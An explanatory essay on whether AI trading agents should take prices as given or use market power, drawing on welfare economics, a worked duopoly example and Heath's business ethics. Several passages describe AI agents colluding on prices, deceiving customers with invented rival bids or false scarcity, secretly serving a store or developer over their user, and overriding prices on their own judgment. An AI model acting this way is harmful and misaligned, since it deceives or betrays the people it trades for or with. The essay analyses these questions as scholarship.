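# Should AI agents that trade in markets take prices as given or use their power over them?

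## What does it mean for an agent to follow a price or to override it?

An AI trading agent is software that sets prices, haggles or buys on behalf of someone else. Some are narrow programs that only adjust the price of something like a hotel room or a litre of petrol. Others are language-model agents, which use the technology behind ChatGPT to act through tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a messaging channel. Either kind can take a price as given and decide only whether to trade at it, or it can seek a better price for the person or firm it serves, by means ranging from ordinary haggling to secretly colluding with a competitor. Economists developed most of the vocabulary for this distinction with human traders in mind, and nearly all of it applies to AI agents too.

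An agent's principal is the person or firm it trades for. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses the word for anyone who deploys an agent, whether a shopper looking for a television or a platform offering the agent to its customers. So the person typing to an agent is not always its principal. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which users control and take from shop to shop, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to users the way a bowling alley rents out shoes. A shopper who asks a store's own assistant for the best deal may well be talking to an agent that works for the store.

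Automated selling is well established, and algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Automated buying is newer. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) put the year's rise in AI traffic to American retail sites at 91%, but that figure counts consumers who clicked through from an AI service, not purchases by agents. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, counts only orders that agents placed themselves. It reports 197 times as many of these around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, at an average of $218 each. But Forter sells its services to the merchants concerned, and it gives a multiple rather than a number of orders, so the base may have been tiny. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, describes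 a trial in which the card company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

These shopping agents mostly find a product, fill a cart and pay the shop's asking price. For agents that haggle, we have to look to experiments such as *Project Deal* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic set up a small classifieds market in its San Francisco office. Agents built on its model Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees and struck 186 deals without consulting their principals along the way.

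### What a price conveys, and who can take it as given

A market price carries information about scarcity and value to people who could not have gathered it themselves. Economists call that information the price signal, and the classic account of it is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a new use for tin is found, or a source of supply fails, and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers who use tin do not need to know which of these happened. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute, whose price then rises and leads other people to economise. Tens of thousands of users move in the right direction without being ordered to, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

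Hayek's manufacturers don't need to know why the price of tin rose, because both of his causes really do make tin scarcer. But a large dealer could also push the price up by locking half its stock in a warehouse. The manufacturers would see the same rise and economise in the same way, even though tin was scarce only because the dealer was withholding it.

Careless buying can also make prices a worse signal of what people want. Hadfield and Koh consider shopping agents that misread what their principals want. Prices will still reflect people's wants as long as each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favor the same marketplace, their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out, even though no single shopper can influence the price.

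A price taker treats the market price as fixed and decides only how much to buy or sell at it. The usual example is a wheat farmer. If wheat sells for $200 a tonne, the farmer grows more until another tonne would cost $200 to grow. Holding back part of the crop would not raise the price, because one farm produces a tiny share of the world's wheat.

If every trader takes the price as given, no one is left to change it, and this matters a good deal for software that sets prices. Many models bring in an imaginary auctioneer who raises the price whenever buyers want more than sellers offer. The economist Franklin Fisher counted this as a major defect, since it describes "nobody's actual behaviour in most markets". *Toward a theory of price adjustment* (Arrow, 1959) had already pointed out that the theory of perfect competition has room for rational decisions only about quantities, not about prices.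 The paper's remedy, as reprinted in *Foundations of price dynamics* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977), implies that perfect competition can prevail only at equilibrium, when supply matches demand. While a market is still adjusting, a firm cannot count on selling all it likes at the going price, so it has to try prices out and is temporarily in the position of a small monopolist.

An agent that posts prices for a shop is never a price taker in the strict sense, because it has to enter some number. But a seller can set its own price and still have no pricing power, as the economist Brian Albrecht shows in *I don't care who sets the price* with two sellers of the same good. One has announced a price of $10. If the other asks $10.01, it gets no customers, and if it asks $9.99, it gets all of them.

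An agent that posts prices is a price taker in a looser sense if it prices at or near its cost, as though it could not move the market, and does not test how much more its customers would pay. An agent that really cannot move the market has no decision to make. The argument about how agents ought to behave concerns agents that could move the price and would have to refrain from doing so.

Market power is the ability to move a price in one's own favour by changing what one offers, bids or withholds. Buyers can have it as well as sellers. For example, a dairy company that buys half of a region's milk can lower the price by buying less. Market power is easiest to get in a thin market, where there are so few traders or trades that a single participant can move the price. The market in Project Deal was extremely thin. It had one broken folding bike for sale, which sold for $65 in one run of the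 experiment and $38 in another, and there was no going price for such a bike that the buyer or seller could have taken as given.

Here, overriding a price means moving or evading it for the principal's gain. A dealer moves the price of tin by keeping tin off the market, and evades it by charging double to a customer who doesn't know what tin costs.

An agent might also override a price in a second sense, by disregarding it because it omits a cost that falls on other people. For example, it might book a train instead of a cheaper flight because the airfare leaves out the harm done by the plane's emissions. Economists call such a cost an externality. Geanakoplos recounts in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium* that Arrow's later work made clear that the resulting losses can be attributed to missing markets. Nobody trades clean air, for instance, so it has no price for an agent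 to follow. Overriding a price in this second sense usually costs the principal money, and the arguments for and against it have little to do with market power.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell an identical good, which costs each firm $10 a unit to make, including an ordinary return on capital. Demand is Q = 100 − P, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units buyers take. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take the total.

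When the price equals the cost, $10, buyers take 90 units. The buyer who values the product most would have paid almost $100 and the last buyer only $10, so buyers gain an average of $45 a unit, or $4,050 in all. Sellers only cover their costs. No other price gives buyers and sellers a larger combined gain. Economists have proved that this result holds for competitive markets in general under certain conditions.

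Now let each firm do the best it can for itself. If the firms bring q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, and firm 1 earns its margin over cost times its sales:

profit₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

Firm 1 earns the most by choosing q₁ = (90 − q₂) / 2, and firm 2 by choosing q₂ = (90 − q₁) / 2. Both conditions hold only when each firm sells 30 units. The price is then $40, and each firm earns $30 on each unit, or $900 in total. If one firm sold a 31st unit, it would make $29 on that unit, but the price would fall to $39 and the firm would lose $1 on each of its other 30 units, leaving it $1 worse off. The $40 price is the Nash price, which is the price that results when each seller does the best it can for itself in a single round, given what the others do.

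Buyers now gain 1,800 and the two sellers together gain the same, for a total of 3,600. The missing 450 is the gain lost on 30 units that buyers valued above their cost but that are no longer sold. *Some Economic Issues in Robinson-Patman Land* gives the general rule that the welfare cost of monopoly is roughly half the fall in quantity times the rise in price, which here is 30 × 30 / 2 = 450.

If the two firms acted as one, they would choose the total output Q that maximises their joint profit, (90 − Q) × Q. That output is 45 units, or 22.5 each, and it sells at $55, which is called the monopoly price.

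| Outcome | Price | Units per seller | Profit per seller | Buyers' gain | Total gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost pricing | 10 | 45 | 0 | 4,050 | 0 |
| Nash | 40 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 | 450 |
| Monopoly | 55 | 22.5 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

Moving from the Nash equilibrium to monopoly adds only 225 to the sellers' joint profit but costs buyers 787.5, or $3.50 for every dollar the sellers gain.

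If the price in this market were $40 or $55, a price taker would keep selling more until the price fell to $10, the cost of making another unit. One such firm is enough to bring the price down if it can serve the whole market, because its rival cannot hold the price up alone. Compared with the Nash outcome, the price taker's principal gives up 900 in profit, the rival's owner loses another 900 without having had any say, and buyers gain 2,250.

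An agent that copies its rival's price of $55 follows a price in the everyday sense, but it also helps keep the price at the monopoly level. A rule that told agents to "match the market" would allow this.

Researchers who test pricing algorithms want a single number for how far sellers have moved from competition toward monopoly. The usual one is the profit-gain index, which measures how far profits lie between the Nash level and the monopoly level. In this market it is:

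index = (average profit per seller − 900) / (1,012.5 − 900)

The index is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Between them, it rises faster at first than the price does, because profit climbs fastest just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. At $47.50, halfway between the two prices, each seller earns about 984 and the index is 0.75. When sellers price at cost, the index is −8, so a score of 0 is far from the best outcome for buyers.

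The score also depends on which game the sellers are playing. Suppose the same two firms posted prices, as Albrecht's sellers do, instead of choosing quantities. Each could capture the whole market by undercutting the other by a cent, so they would keep undercutting until the price fell to around $10. A price of $40 scores 900 / 1,012.5, or about 0.89, when measured from that Nash price, where profits are zero, but it scores 0 when measured from the Nash price of the quantity-setting game.

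### Five kinds of conduct

People who discuss AI agents in markets often treat kinds of conduct that work quite differently as the same, and the two-seller market helps to distinguish them.

Price taking leads to the $10 outcome. A price-taking agent sells whenever the price covers the cost of one more unit, or buys whenever the good is worth the price to its principal, and ignores its own trade's effect on the price.

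When each firm uses its market power unilaterally, the price is $40. Each firm holds back 15 of the 45 units it would have sold at cost, and it would do so even if the market opened for a single day and the two firms had never been in contact. Economists call a price supracompetitive only if sellers hold it above the Nash price, so the term doesn't apply to $40, even though that is four times cost. Much hard bargaining is also a unilateral use of market power, since a bargainer who threatens to walk away is withholding a trade. Hadfield and Koh cite an old finding that a principal often does better to send an agent who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. With software, the principal can in theory make the agent as stubborn as it likes. If both sides choose stubborn agents, the agents may fail to agree on trades that would have benefited everyone.

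An agent with better information can get a better deal from the particular person it is trading with without moving any market price. An information gap is a difference in what the two sides of a trade know, or in how well they can use it. Anthropic deliberately created one in two of Project Deal's four runs by giving some participants its strongest model of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, without telling them which they had. An Opus agent sold the folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across items that both models sold, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the deals of both models almost identically for fairness. They were a self-selected group of colleagues in one office, but the result shows that a gap in skill can shift money between principals without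 the losing side noticing.

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. For example, two agents that reprice every morning might each learn that a price cut on Monday brings a matching cut on Tuesday, so both stop cutting and the price stays at $50. The price stays up because the same sellers meet again. In a single round it would not last, because if one firm held to its monopoly share of 22.5 units, the other could sell 33.75 and earn about 1,139 instead of 1,012.5.

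In explicit collusion, rivals communicate to agree on prices, output or market shares, but the resulting figures can be exactly the same as in tacit collusion. Two firms charging $55 have a profit-gain index of 1 whether or not they wrote to each other. Deception also involves a message, but one sent to a customer or supplier, as when an agent invents a rival bid or claims that only one unit is left when the warehouse is full. The law treats price fixing and lying to customers separately, but both pose the same problem for anyone judging an agent's conduct. The agent's price history will not reveal either of them, so an investigator needs to see what the agent wrote and to whom.

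## What speaks for an agent that takes prices as given?

The economic case for price taking starts from what a single trader can know. Hayek's tin users, who respond correctly to a shortage they have never heard of, are part of a larger argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* about who should make economic decisions. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is idle. No planner can collect this knowledge in statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a given decision. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person knows little about the rest of the economy, but prices supply the missing information in a very compressed form.

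An AI agent that buys fish for a restaurant is in a similar position. It may know from the booking system that Friday will be busy and from the stock list that the freezer is full of cod. Nobody else in the fish market knows this, and the agent knows little about how the fishing fleet is doing. If it compares the price of cod with what another crate is worth to the restaurant, its decision draws on both what it knows about the restaurant and what others know about the fleet.

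Hayek's argument supports acting on prices more clearly than it supports never moving them. He defended the arbitrageur, who profits from differences between local prices, and objected to the common feeling that such gains are almost dishonest. An agent that buys cod in one port and sells it in another moves the two prices closer together, and each then reflects the supply in both ports. But an agent that hoards cod misleads other buyers, as does the dealer who locks tin in a warehouse.

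### The first welfare theorem

Economists have also proved that price taking leads to efficient outcomes under certain conditions. Their result, the first welfare theorem, applies to a competitive equilibrium, in which consumers and firms all treat prices as fixed, every consumer buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm picks its most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand for every good. Any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

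The lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) give two conditions for the theorem to hold: everyone takes prices as given, and every relevant good trades at a publicly known price. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, spells out that one person's consumption must not affect another's well-being, and one firm's production must not affect what another firm can make. The proof also assumes that people would always prefer some small change to what they have. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls the theorem's assumptions "extraordinarily weak", partly because it starts from an economy already in equilibrium, though some economies have no equilibrium.

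Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, proves the theorem by contradiction. Suppose a competitive equilibrium is not efficient. Then some other feasible allocation makes at least one person, Bob, better off and nobody worse off. Bob already had the best bundle he could afford, so the better one must cost more than he had to spend. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought something they liked more. In total, the new allocation therefore costs more at the going prices than the old one did.

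Everything people consume comes from what they started with or from what firms make. What they started with hasn't changed, so the firms' new production plans must be worth more at the going prices. At least one firm could therefore have earned a higher profit, which is a contradiction because every firm had already chosen its most profitable plan at those prices.

The argument uses price taking when Bob and the firm choose the best option at fixed prices. In the two-seller market, a firm at the Nash price of $40 could add $30 to its profit by selling one more unit if the price stayed at $40, but it doesn't because the price would fall. The firm has therefore rejected a plan that is more valuable at the going price, so the contradiction does not arise.

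The New Palgrave entry assumes that no trader is "big enough, or motivated enough, to act like a monopolist". A wheat farmer isn't big enough, whereas an AI agent might be big enough but lack the motive because its developer built it that way. The theorem holds in both cases because its proof depends only on what traders do. Long before AI agents existed, the socialist economist Oskar Lange proposed a similar rule for people. A Central Planning Board would announce prices, and factory managers would maximise profit at those prices.

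### What restraint costs

In a thick market, with many traders, a principal loses very little if its agent is the only one that takes prices as given. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied consumers who can misstate how much they would buy at each price. A consumer can usually gain by misstating this, but the gain shrinks to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy grows by adding copies of its existing members or approaches an economy whose equilibrium prices respond smoothly to small changes.

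We can see a similar effect by copying the two-seller market, so that 10 sellers serve five times as many buyers and 100 sellers serve 50 times as many. With n sellers, the Nash price is 10 + 90/(n + 1), and each seller earns 4,050n/(n + 1)². If one seller becomes a price taker while its rivals keep their output unchanged, it doubles its output, the price falls to $10, and it loses its whole profit.

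| Sellers | Nash price | Profit the price taker gives up | Increase in total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.00 | 900 | 450 |
| 10 | 18.18 | 335 | 167 |
| 100 | 10.89 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 4 | 2 |

The last column shows the increase in what buyers and sellers gain as a group. In every row it is half of what the price taker's principal gives up. That exact ratio comes from the example's straight-line demand and constant costs, but it points to a weakness in the large-market argument. As a market gets thicker, taking prices as given costs the principal less, but it also does less good. An agent trading wheat has no reason to trade strategically, whereas one of two sellers would cost its principal a lot by taking prices as given. Whether it may do so depends on what it owes the principal.

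The rules of trade matter as well as the number of traders. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) is named after the property that participants in a mechanism can gain almost nothing by misreporting what they want once enough others take part. An auction of many identical units has this property if all winners pay the same market-clearing price, but not if winners pay their own bids, however many bidders there are. A bidder who must pay its own bid gains nothing by winning a unit at its full value, so it does better to bid just above the price it expects to be enough. An agent instructed to bid its principal's true value would therefore do well in the first auction and badly in the second, so the designer of a marketplace can influence whether honest bidding serves the principal.

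Small traders can also influence prices through the private information their behaviour reveals, rather than through the size of their trades. In *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, producers with such information have a reason to distort their behaviour when there are few of them, but this reason fades as the economy grows. Green found in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that even firms that meet repeatedly cannot sustain strategic behaviour in a large market, because individual firms are not visible enough, except when "extraordinarily precise information" is available. Software that records every rival's price by the hour may come closer to that exception than human managers did.

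### Software agents built as price takers

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Wellman built WALRAS, a system for dividing resources among programs without a central planner. Its software agents took prices as given. Wellman called the approach market-oriented programming in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*.

WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. An agent works out how much of the good it would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming that the prices of all other goods stay fixed, and submits that curve to the auction. The auction adds up the curves and finds the price at which supply equals demand. When it posts a new price, agents recalculate any bids for other goods that depended on the old one. The process ends when every auction has cleared and no agent has a bid left to revise. Agents keep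 their costs and preferences private, and they don't have to know that other agents exist.

This process doesn't always settle down, but it does if a rise in the price of one good never reduces the demand for another, a condition economists call gross substitutability. Butter and margarine meet this condition, but printers and ink don't, because when printers cost more, people buy fewer of them and need less ink. Prices also swung back and forth when all the agents revised their bids at once and overreacted together, so WALRAS had them revise their bids in random order.

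Wellman's main example had two shippers, each with 10 units of cargo to move across a small network. Each shipper could use a direct link or a detour, and both detours ran over the same congested link. In one version, the shippers shared the cost of each link in proportion to their use. The total cost was 1,143, while the lowest possible was 1,136. On the shared link, each shipper paid the average cost, about 16 per unit. But another unit of cargo there added about 28 to the total, because it also raised the cost of the cargo already using the link.

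Wellman then added a carrier agent for each link, which sold transport at the cost of the last unit it carried. The shippers moved some cargo off the shared link, and the total cost fell to 1,136.

The saving was under 1%, and Wellman achieved it by programming the carriers to act as price takers. Each carrier was the only seller on its link, and a real firm in that position would probably have charged more. Wellman also controlled the carriers' profits, which he divided evenly between the shippers. He acknowledged that an agent with market power gives up profit by taking prices as given, and suggested that designers could hide the market's structure from agents so that they couldn't exploit it. On an open market, an agent's principal keeps the profit and can switch to a tougher agent, so no single designer can impose price taking on everyone.

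### When following the price is not enough

The shippers who shared costs were also following prices. They overused the congested link because its price left out part of the cost they imposed on each other, an externality that the first welfare theorem doesn't cover.

The New Palgrave entry describes two standard remedies. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm that each additional unit does to others, so that a polluting factory pays the full cost of its output. Ronald Coase proposed clear legal rights instead. If a downwind factory has a right to clean air, the polluter must pay for the damage, and if the polluter has a right to emit smoke, its neighbour can pay it to emit less. If bargaining costs nothing, the two factories reach an efficient outcome either way.

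Clean air is one of many things that people can't buy at a market price. A farmer can't insure against every kind of bad harvest, for instance, so she may plant a safe crop when a riskier one would be worth more on average. According to the encyclopedia article *Pareto efficiency*, the Greenwald–Stiglitz theorem shows that outcomes will generally be inefficient if markets are incomplete or information is imperfect. No real economy has a market for everything, so the first welfare theorem never applies exactly.

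Even when it does apply, an efficient outcome can be terrible. Hammond's example is a dictator who consumes everything except what his slaves need to stay alive. That arrangement is Pareto efficient if no slave could gain without someone else losing. If price taking lowers the price in the two-seller market from $40 to $10, buyers could compensate the sellers in full and still be $450 ahead. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that the possibility of compensation was enough to justify such a change. But a price-taking agent doesn't arrange compensation. If the sellers are smallholders and the buyer is a supermarket chain, price taking by the sellers' agents moves money from poor people to a rich company.

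Economists usually answer that governments should redistribute money separately and leave the rest to markets. The second welfare theorem supports this in principle. Competitive markets can reach almost any efficient outcome, given the right lump-sum transfers (payments that don't depend on anything people do). But such transfers are very hard to arrange. Lipsey, in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, notes that William Baumol called the second theorem a "fairy tale".

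### The second best

An additional price taker doesn't necessarily bring the economy closer to efficiency. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer desirable, a result known as the theorem of the second best.

Suppose each unit in the two-seller market causes $20 of pollution damage to people living near the factories. The table below shows the combined gain of buyers and sellers, minus the damage, with and without a $20 pollution tax. Tax revenue counts as part of the gain because the government can spend it.

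| Sellers' conduct | Tax per unit | Price | Units sold | Total gain after damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral market power | 0 | 40.00 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Price taking | 0 | 10.00 | 90 | 2,250 |
| Unilateral market power | 20 | 53.33 | 46.7 | 2,178 |
| Price taking | 20 | 30.00 | 70 | 2,450 |

A unit costs society $30 once pollution damage is included, so the ideal output is 70 units. Firms that use their market power make 10 too few, and price takers who pay no tax make 20 too many. If one firm's agent became a price taker while pollution stayed untaxed, its principal would lose $900 and the total gain would fall by $150. The tax alone would also make things worse, but price taking and the tax together would help.

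Distorted choices by agents can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI system biases its recommendations to lower a monopolist's price. In related work by Dai and Koh, agents buy goods that don't quite match what their principals want, which can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* (Cato Journal) says the theorem might suit blackboard demonstrations but can't advance the analysis of public issues. The pollution example does depend on the damage per unit, which nobody would know precisely. The example puts it at $20, but if it were below $15, price taking without a tax would raise the total gain. This uncertainty doesn't make the simple case for price taking sound, because anyone who defends price taking as an improvement in a polluting industry is also making an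 assumption about the damage.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, a philosophy paper, extends the theorem from policy to the choice of abstract normative principles. The claim that an agent in an actual market should take prices as given therefore needs an argument about that market. It doesn't follow from the fact that everyone in an ideal market does so.

### Should an agent correct a wrong price itself?

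An agent that has good reason to think a price is wrong could act on the price it thinks is right. For example, when comparing two products, it could add $20 to the cost of the one that causes $20 of pollution. One reason to allow this is that governments often tax a harm years late or not at all. Hayek's point about local knowledge also applies. An agent that schedules deliveries may know that its vans block a particular street every morning well before anyone at city hall does.

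But the agent usually knows much less about the harm than about its principal's business. In Hammond's account, the right charge for a harm is the sum of the damage to everyone it affects, and the same change may hurt some people and benefit others. The agent would also have to know which corrections the price already includes. If a fuel tax covers the damage from driving, an agent that adds its own surcharge counts that damage twice. And a correction by one seller may achieve nothing. Suppose the two firms post prices for identical goods and one adds $20 for pollution. Unlike a tax, which applies to both firms, this surcharge sends customers to the other firm, whose factory pollutes just as much.

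Self-interest is a further problem. In the pollution example without a tax, a price of $40 gives a better outcome than a price of $10. A polluting firm could therefore defend its market power on environmental grounds while keeping an extra $30 on every unit. The neighbours would breathe somewhat cleaner air but get no compensation for the remaining damage. A correction that earns the principal money deserves much more suspicion than one that costs it money, such as booking a train instead of a cheaper flight.

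Taxes and general rules are therefore the better default for correcting prices. They apply to every competitor, and the public can see the rate and argue about it. A principal can still tell its agent to spend more to avoid some harm, and the agent can follow that instruction without a theory of the whole economy.

When a harm falls on a few identifiable people, Coase's solution may be more practical for AI agents than it has been for humans. It depends on low bargaining costs, and Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce transaction costs substantially. If the residents of the blocked street had a legal right to keep it clear, the delivery company's agent could offer to pay them for using it between six and seven in the morning, and the residents' agents could refuse.

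## What does an agent owe its principal, and what does it owe everyone else?

An agent that takes prices as given when it could earn more by influencing them sacrifices its principal's profit. In the two-seller market, the first firm whose agent becomes a price taker loses $900, while the agent loses nothing. The firm's owners are free to make that sacrifice, but it is less clear that their software may make it for them, or that a developer may build the software to do so.

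### Loyalty to the principal

The law of agency has long held that a person who agrees to act for someone else has a fiduciary duty to put that person's interests ahead of her own in the matter. Suppose an estate agent hides a $400,000 offer for a client's house and recommends one of $380,000 because she thinks houses in the town cost too much. She has broken her duty, even if she is sincere about house prices. In company law, the philosopher Joseph Heath notes in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, courts similarly treat senior managers as fiduciaries of the firm and directors as fiduciaries of its shareholders.

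Heath goes further in his 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*. According to *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists* (Mejia and Mass, 2024), he holds that once a principal delegates something she may do, her agent must do it. A homeowner may sell cheaply to a young family she likes, but her estate agent may not do so without asking her. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that could lawfully have got its user $50 off a sofa but didn't try has let the user down.

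This argument settles who may give up a gain, but not which gains are fair to take. A principal can't delegate a permission she doesn't have, and Heath himself limits the duties of both parties to healthy ways of competing. The argument is also much weaker if the developer discloses the restraint. If a developer announces that its agent will never invent a rival offer, a user who chooses that agent has accepted the limit, as a client does when hiring a lawyer known for refusing to bluff.

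Secret restraint is harder to defend, partly because it looks the same as disloyalty. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that AI agents may also serve "shadow principals", such as the developer, a platform or an advertiser. If a shopping agent doesn't press a store for a discount, it might object to haggling or it might be working for the store, and the user pays the same price in both cases.

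Some business ethicists would extend loyalty to everyone a firm deals with, including customers and suppliers. Heath replies that nobody has a duty to advance an opponent's interests in a contest. A buyer's agent that owed equal loyalty to the seller would have no reason to pay $38 for a folding bike rather than $65. But it could still owe the seller something less than loyalty, such as the truth, and Heath's own theory is an attempt to work out what those lesser duties are.

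### Heath's market failures approach

Heath starts from everyday morality, much of which stops people from making each other worse off. A subway passenger would rather leave a newspaper on the seat than carry it to a bin, but if everyone did that, the trains would be dirty. A rule against littering leaves all passengers better off.

When two competing shops take turns cutting the price of the same lamp, both lose profit, and both would gain by stopping. Yet society encourages them to carry on, and antitrust law forbids them to agree to stop. Heath's explanation is that other people benefit. Buyers pay less, more worthwhile trades take place, and prices give everyone better information about what is scarce. If petrol-station owners treated their rivals as they would like to be treated themselves, they would never cut their prices, and drivers would pay more.

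According to Heath, the losing competitor still suffers a harm, but the benefits to others outweigh it. He thinks people accept this compromise for the sake of a richer economy, but Pouryousefi (2023), in a review of *Ethics for Capitalists*, finds little support in the book for this claim.

The permission to compete ruthlessly comes from these benefits, so it covers only the ways of competing that produce them. A figure skater may practise until her rivals can't keep up, but she may not hire someone to injure them, even though that would also help her win. Heath gives a business example from Hungary in 1994, where paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. This put pressure on other producers to do the same, and the country had an epidemic of lead poisoning.

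The paprika makers exploited an information gap, which is one source of market failure (when a market doesn't reach an efficient outcome). Heath also objects to profiting from externalities and market power. He says firms should not hunt for loopholes, copy a rival's dirty tactics, or break a rule because the fine is low. He accepts hard bargaining and aggressive pricing.

An AI agent that followed Heath's rules would therefore haggle but would not fix prices, collude tacitly or sell a car by hiding its faults. It is much less clear what it would do with unilateral market power. In the 2023 book, sellers may decide how much to produce and what to charge, but must exercise restraint when they have market power. The two firms that charge $40 get that price simply by deciding how much to produce. Mejia and Mass point out that most sellers have some power over their prices, because of a brand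 or a convenient location, and that Heath doesn't make clear what restraint would require of them.

One way to draw the line is by whether the agent's conduct wastes anything. An agent that sells a bike for $65 instead of $38 moves $27 from the buyer to the seller, and the bike still goes to someone who wants it. When the two firms hold back 30 units, $450 of benefit is lost. By this test, hard bargaining becomes objectionable when it prevents a deal that would have suited both parties.

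### Can the theory survive real markets?

Most of Heath's critics object to applying rules drawn from ideal markets to real ones. Heath's rules copy the conditions of perfect competition, and in a flawed economy, meeting one more of these conditions may not help. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, bases this objection on the theorem of the second best. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, also argues that the approach fails outside ideal conditions.

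Heath concedes the point but argues that, because every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, we can judge a firm by the gains from its own dealings without first imagining a perfect economy. Moriarty answers that a price-fixing cartel passes this test, because its customers wouldn't buy if they didn't gain. If Heath looks at society's total gain instead, the original problem returns, as the pollution example showed. Heath could still say that his rules usually do more good than any others, but Moriarty finds no evidence for this in Heath's work.

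Moriarty's objection weakens the duty to restrain market power more than the ban on lying, because some reasons not to lie have nothing to do with efficiency. Christopher McMahon, who proposed a very similar theory in 1981, sometimes let ordinary moral principles such as "do no harm" override efficiency. Heath's 2023 book instead treats dishonesty in sales as permissible unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers avoid dealing with each other. Mejia and Mass reply that no customer forgives a salesperson's lie just because the market still works, and they seem right.

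Another objection is that traders can't know enough to follow a duty to trade only at efficient prices. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) describes a firm that makes its product more cheaply by dumping waste in a river. The efficient amount of dumping may not be zero, because the people downstream are also its customers and might accept some pollution in return for lower prices. To find that amount, the firm would have to know exactly how they weigh the two. If Heath instead asks only that trades benefit both sides, he lets monopolists charge what they like.

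Heath's partial answer is that managers are usually well placed to tell whether a profit comes from cutting costs or from pushing them onto others. An agent doesn't need to know the efficient price of a used car to know that it got a good price by concealing a cracked engine block.

Endörfer and Larue would replace Heath's rules with narrower ones. Traders should look for deals that benefit both sides, avoid racism, sexism and other discrimination, and not exploit market failures when they can foresee that this will cause serious harm. An AI agent could follow these rules more easily, since it would only have to predict serious harm, not calculate efficiency. The rules would also allow most ordinary uses of market power, because paying $40 for something that costs $10 to make rarely does the buyer serious harm.

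Heath's theory barely addresses who ends up with the money. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden 2022) discusses Abraham Singer's complaint that the theory gives managers no duties based on equality. An agent can therefore drive a hard bargain with a destitute seller without breaking any of Heath's rules, provided it tells the truth and has no market power.

### Doing whatever the law allows

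The alternative is to have agents obey the law and leave everything else to lawmakers. Heath attributes this view to Milton Friedman and Albert Carr. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, quotes Friedman's line that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. But Friedman added that firms must stay within the rules of the game, which he took to forbid deception and fraud.

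The case for this view is stronger for AI agents than for human managers. If a developer builds its private idea of a fair profit into millions of agents, voters can't remove that developer the way they can remove a legislature that sets bad rules for markets.

Heath objects that the law is a blunt instrument. It can ban false advertising, but it can hardly ban the phrase "now fat free" on a food that never contained fat. He also cites the energy company Enron, whose traders gamed California's electricity market. An internal legal review of one strategy, exporting power from the state, found no problem except the public-relations risk that the exports might have contributed to the power emergency California had declared the day before.

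Enron needed clever traders to find that strategy. An AI agent told to do anything that isn't illegal could read a rulebook in minutes and test thousands of tactics against it, while lawmakers might take years to close each loophole. Relying on lawmakers also assumes that firms will let them act. Heath points out that the petroleum industry fought the ban on leaded petrol and that American carmakers lobbied against mandatory seat belts.

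The law is therefore better suited to setting general policy than to giving an agent complete instructions. A developer has good reason to leave pollution charges and limits on monopoly pricing to legislators. But it doesn't need a law to know that its agent shouldn't lie about an engine block, and it can put that in the written rules it trains the agent on.

### Countervailing power

The discussion so far has placed the burden of restraint on agents with market power. The people on the other side of the market could also acquire some power. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called this "countervailing power" in 1952. For instance, a large retail chain can resist a large manufacturer's market power in a way that a corner shop can't.

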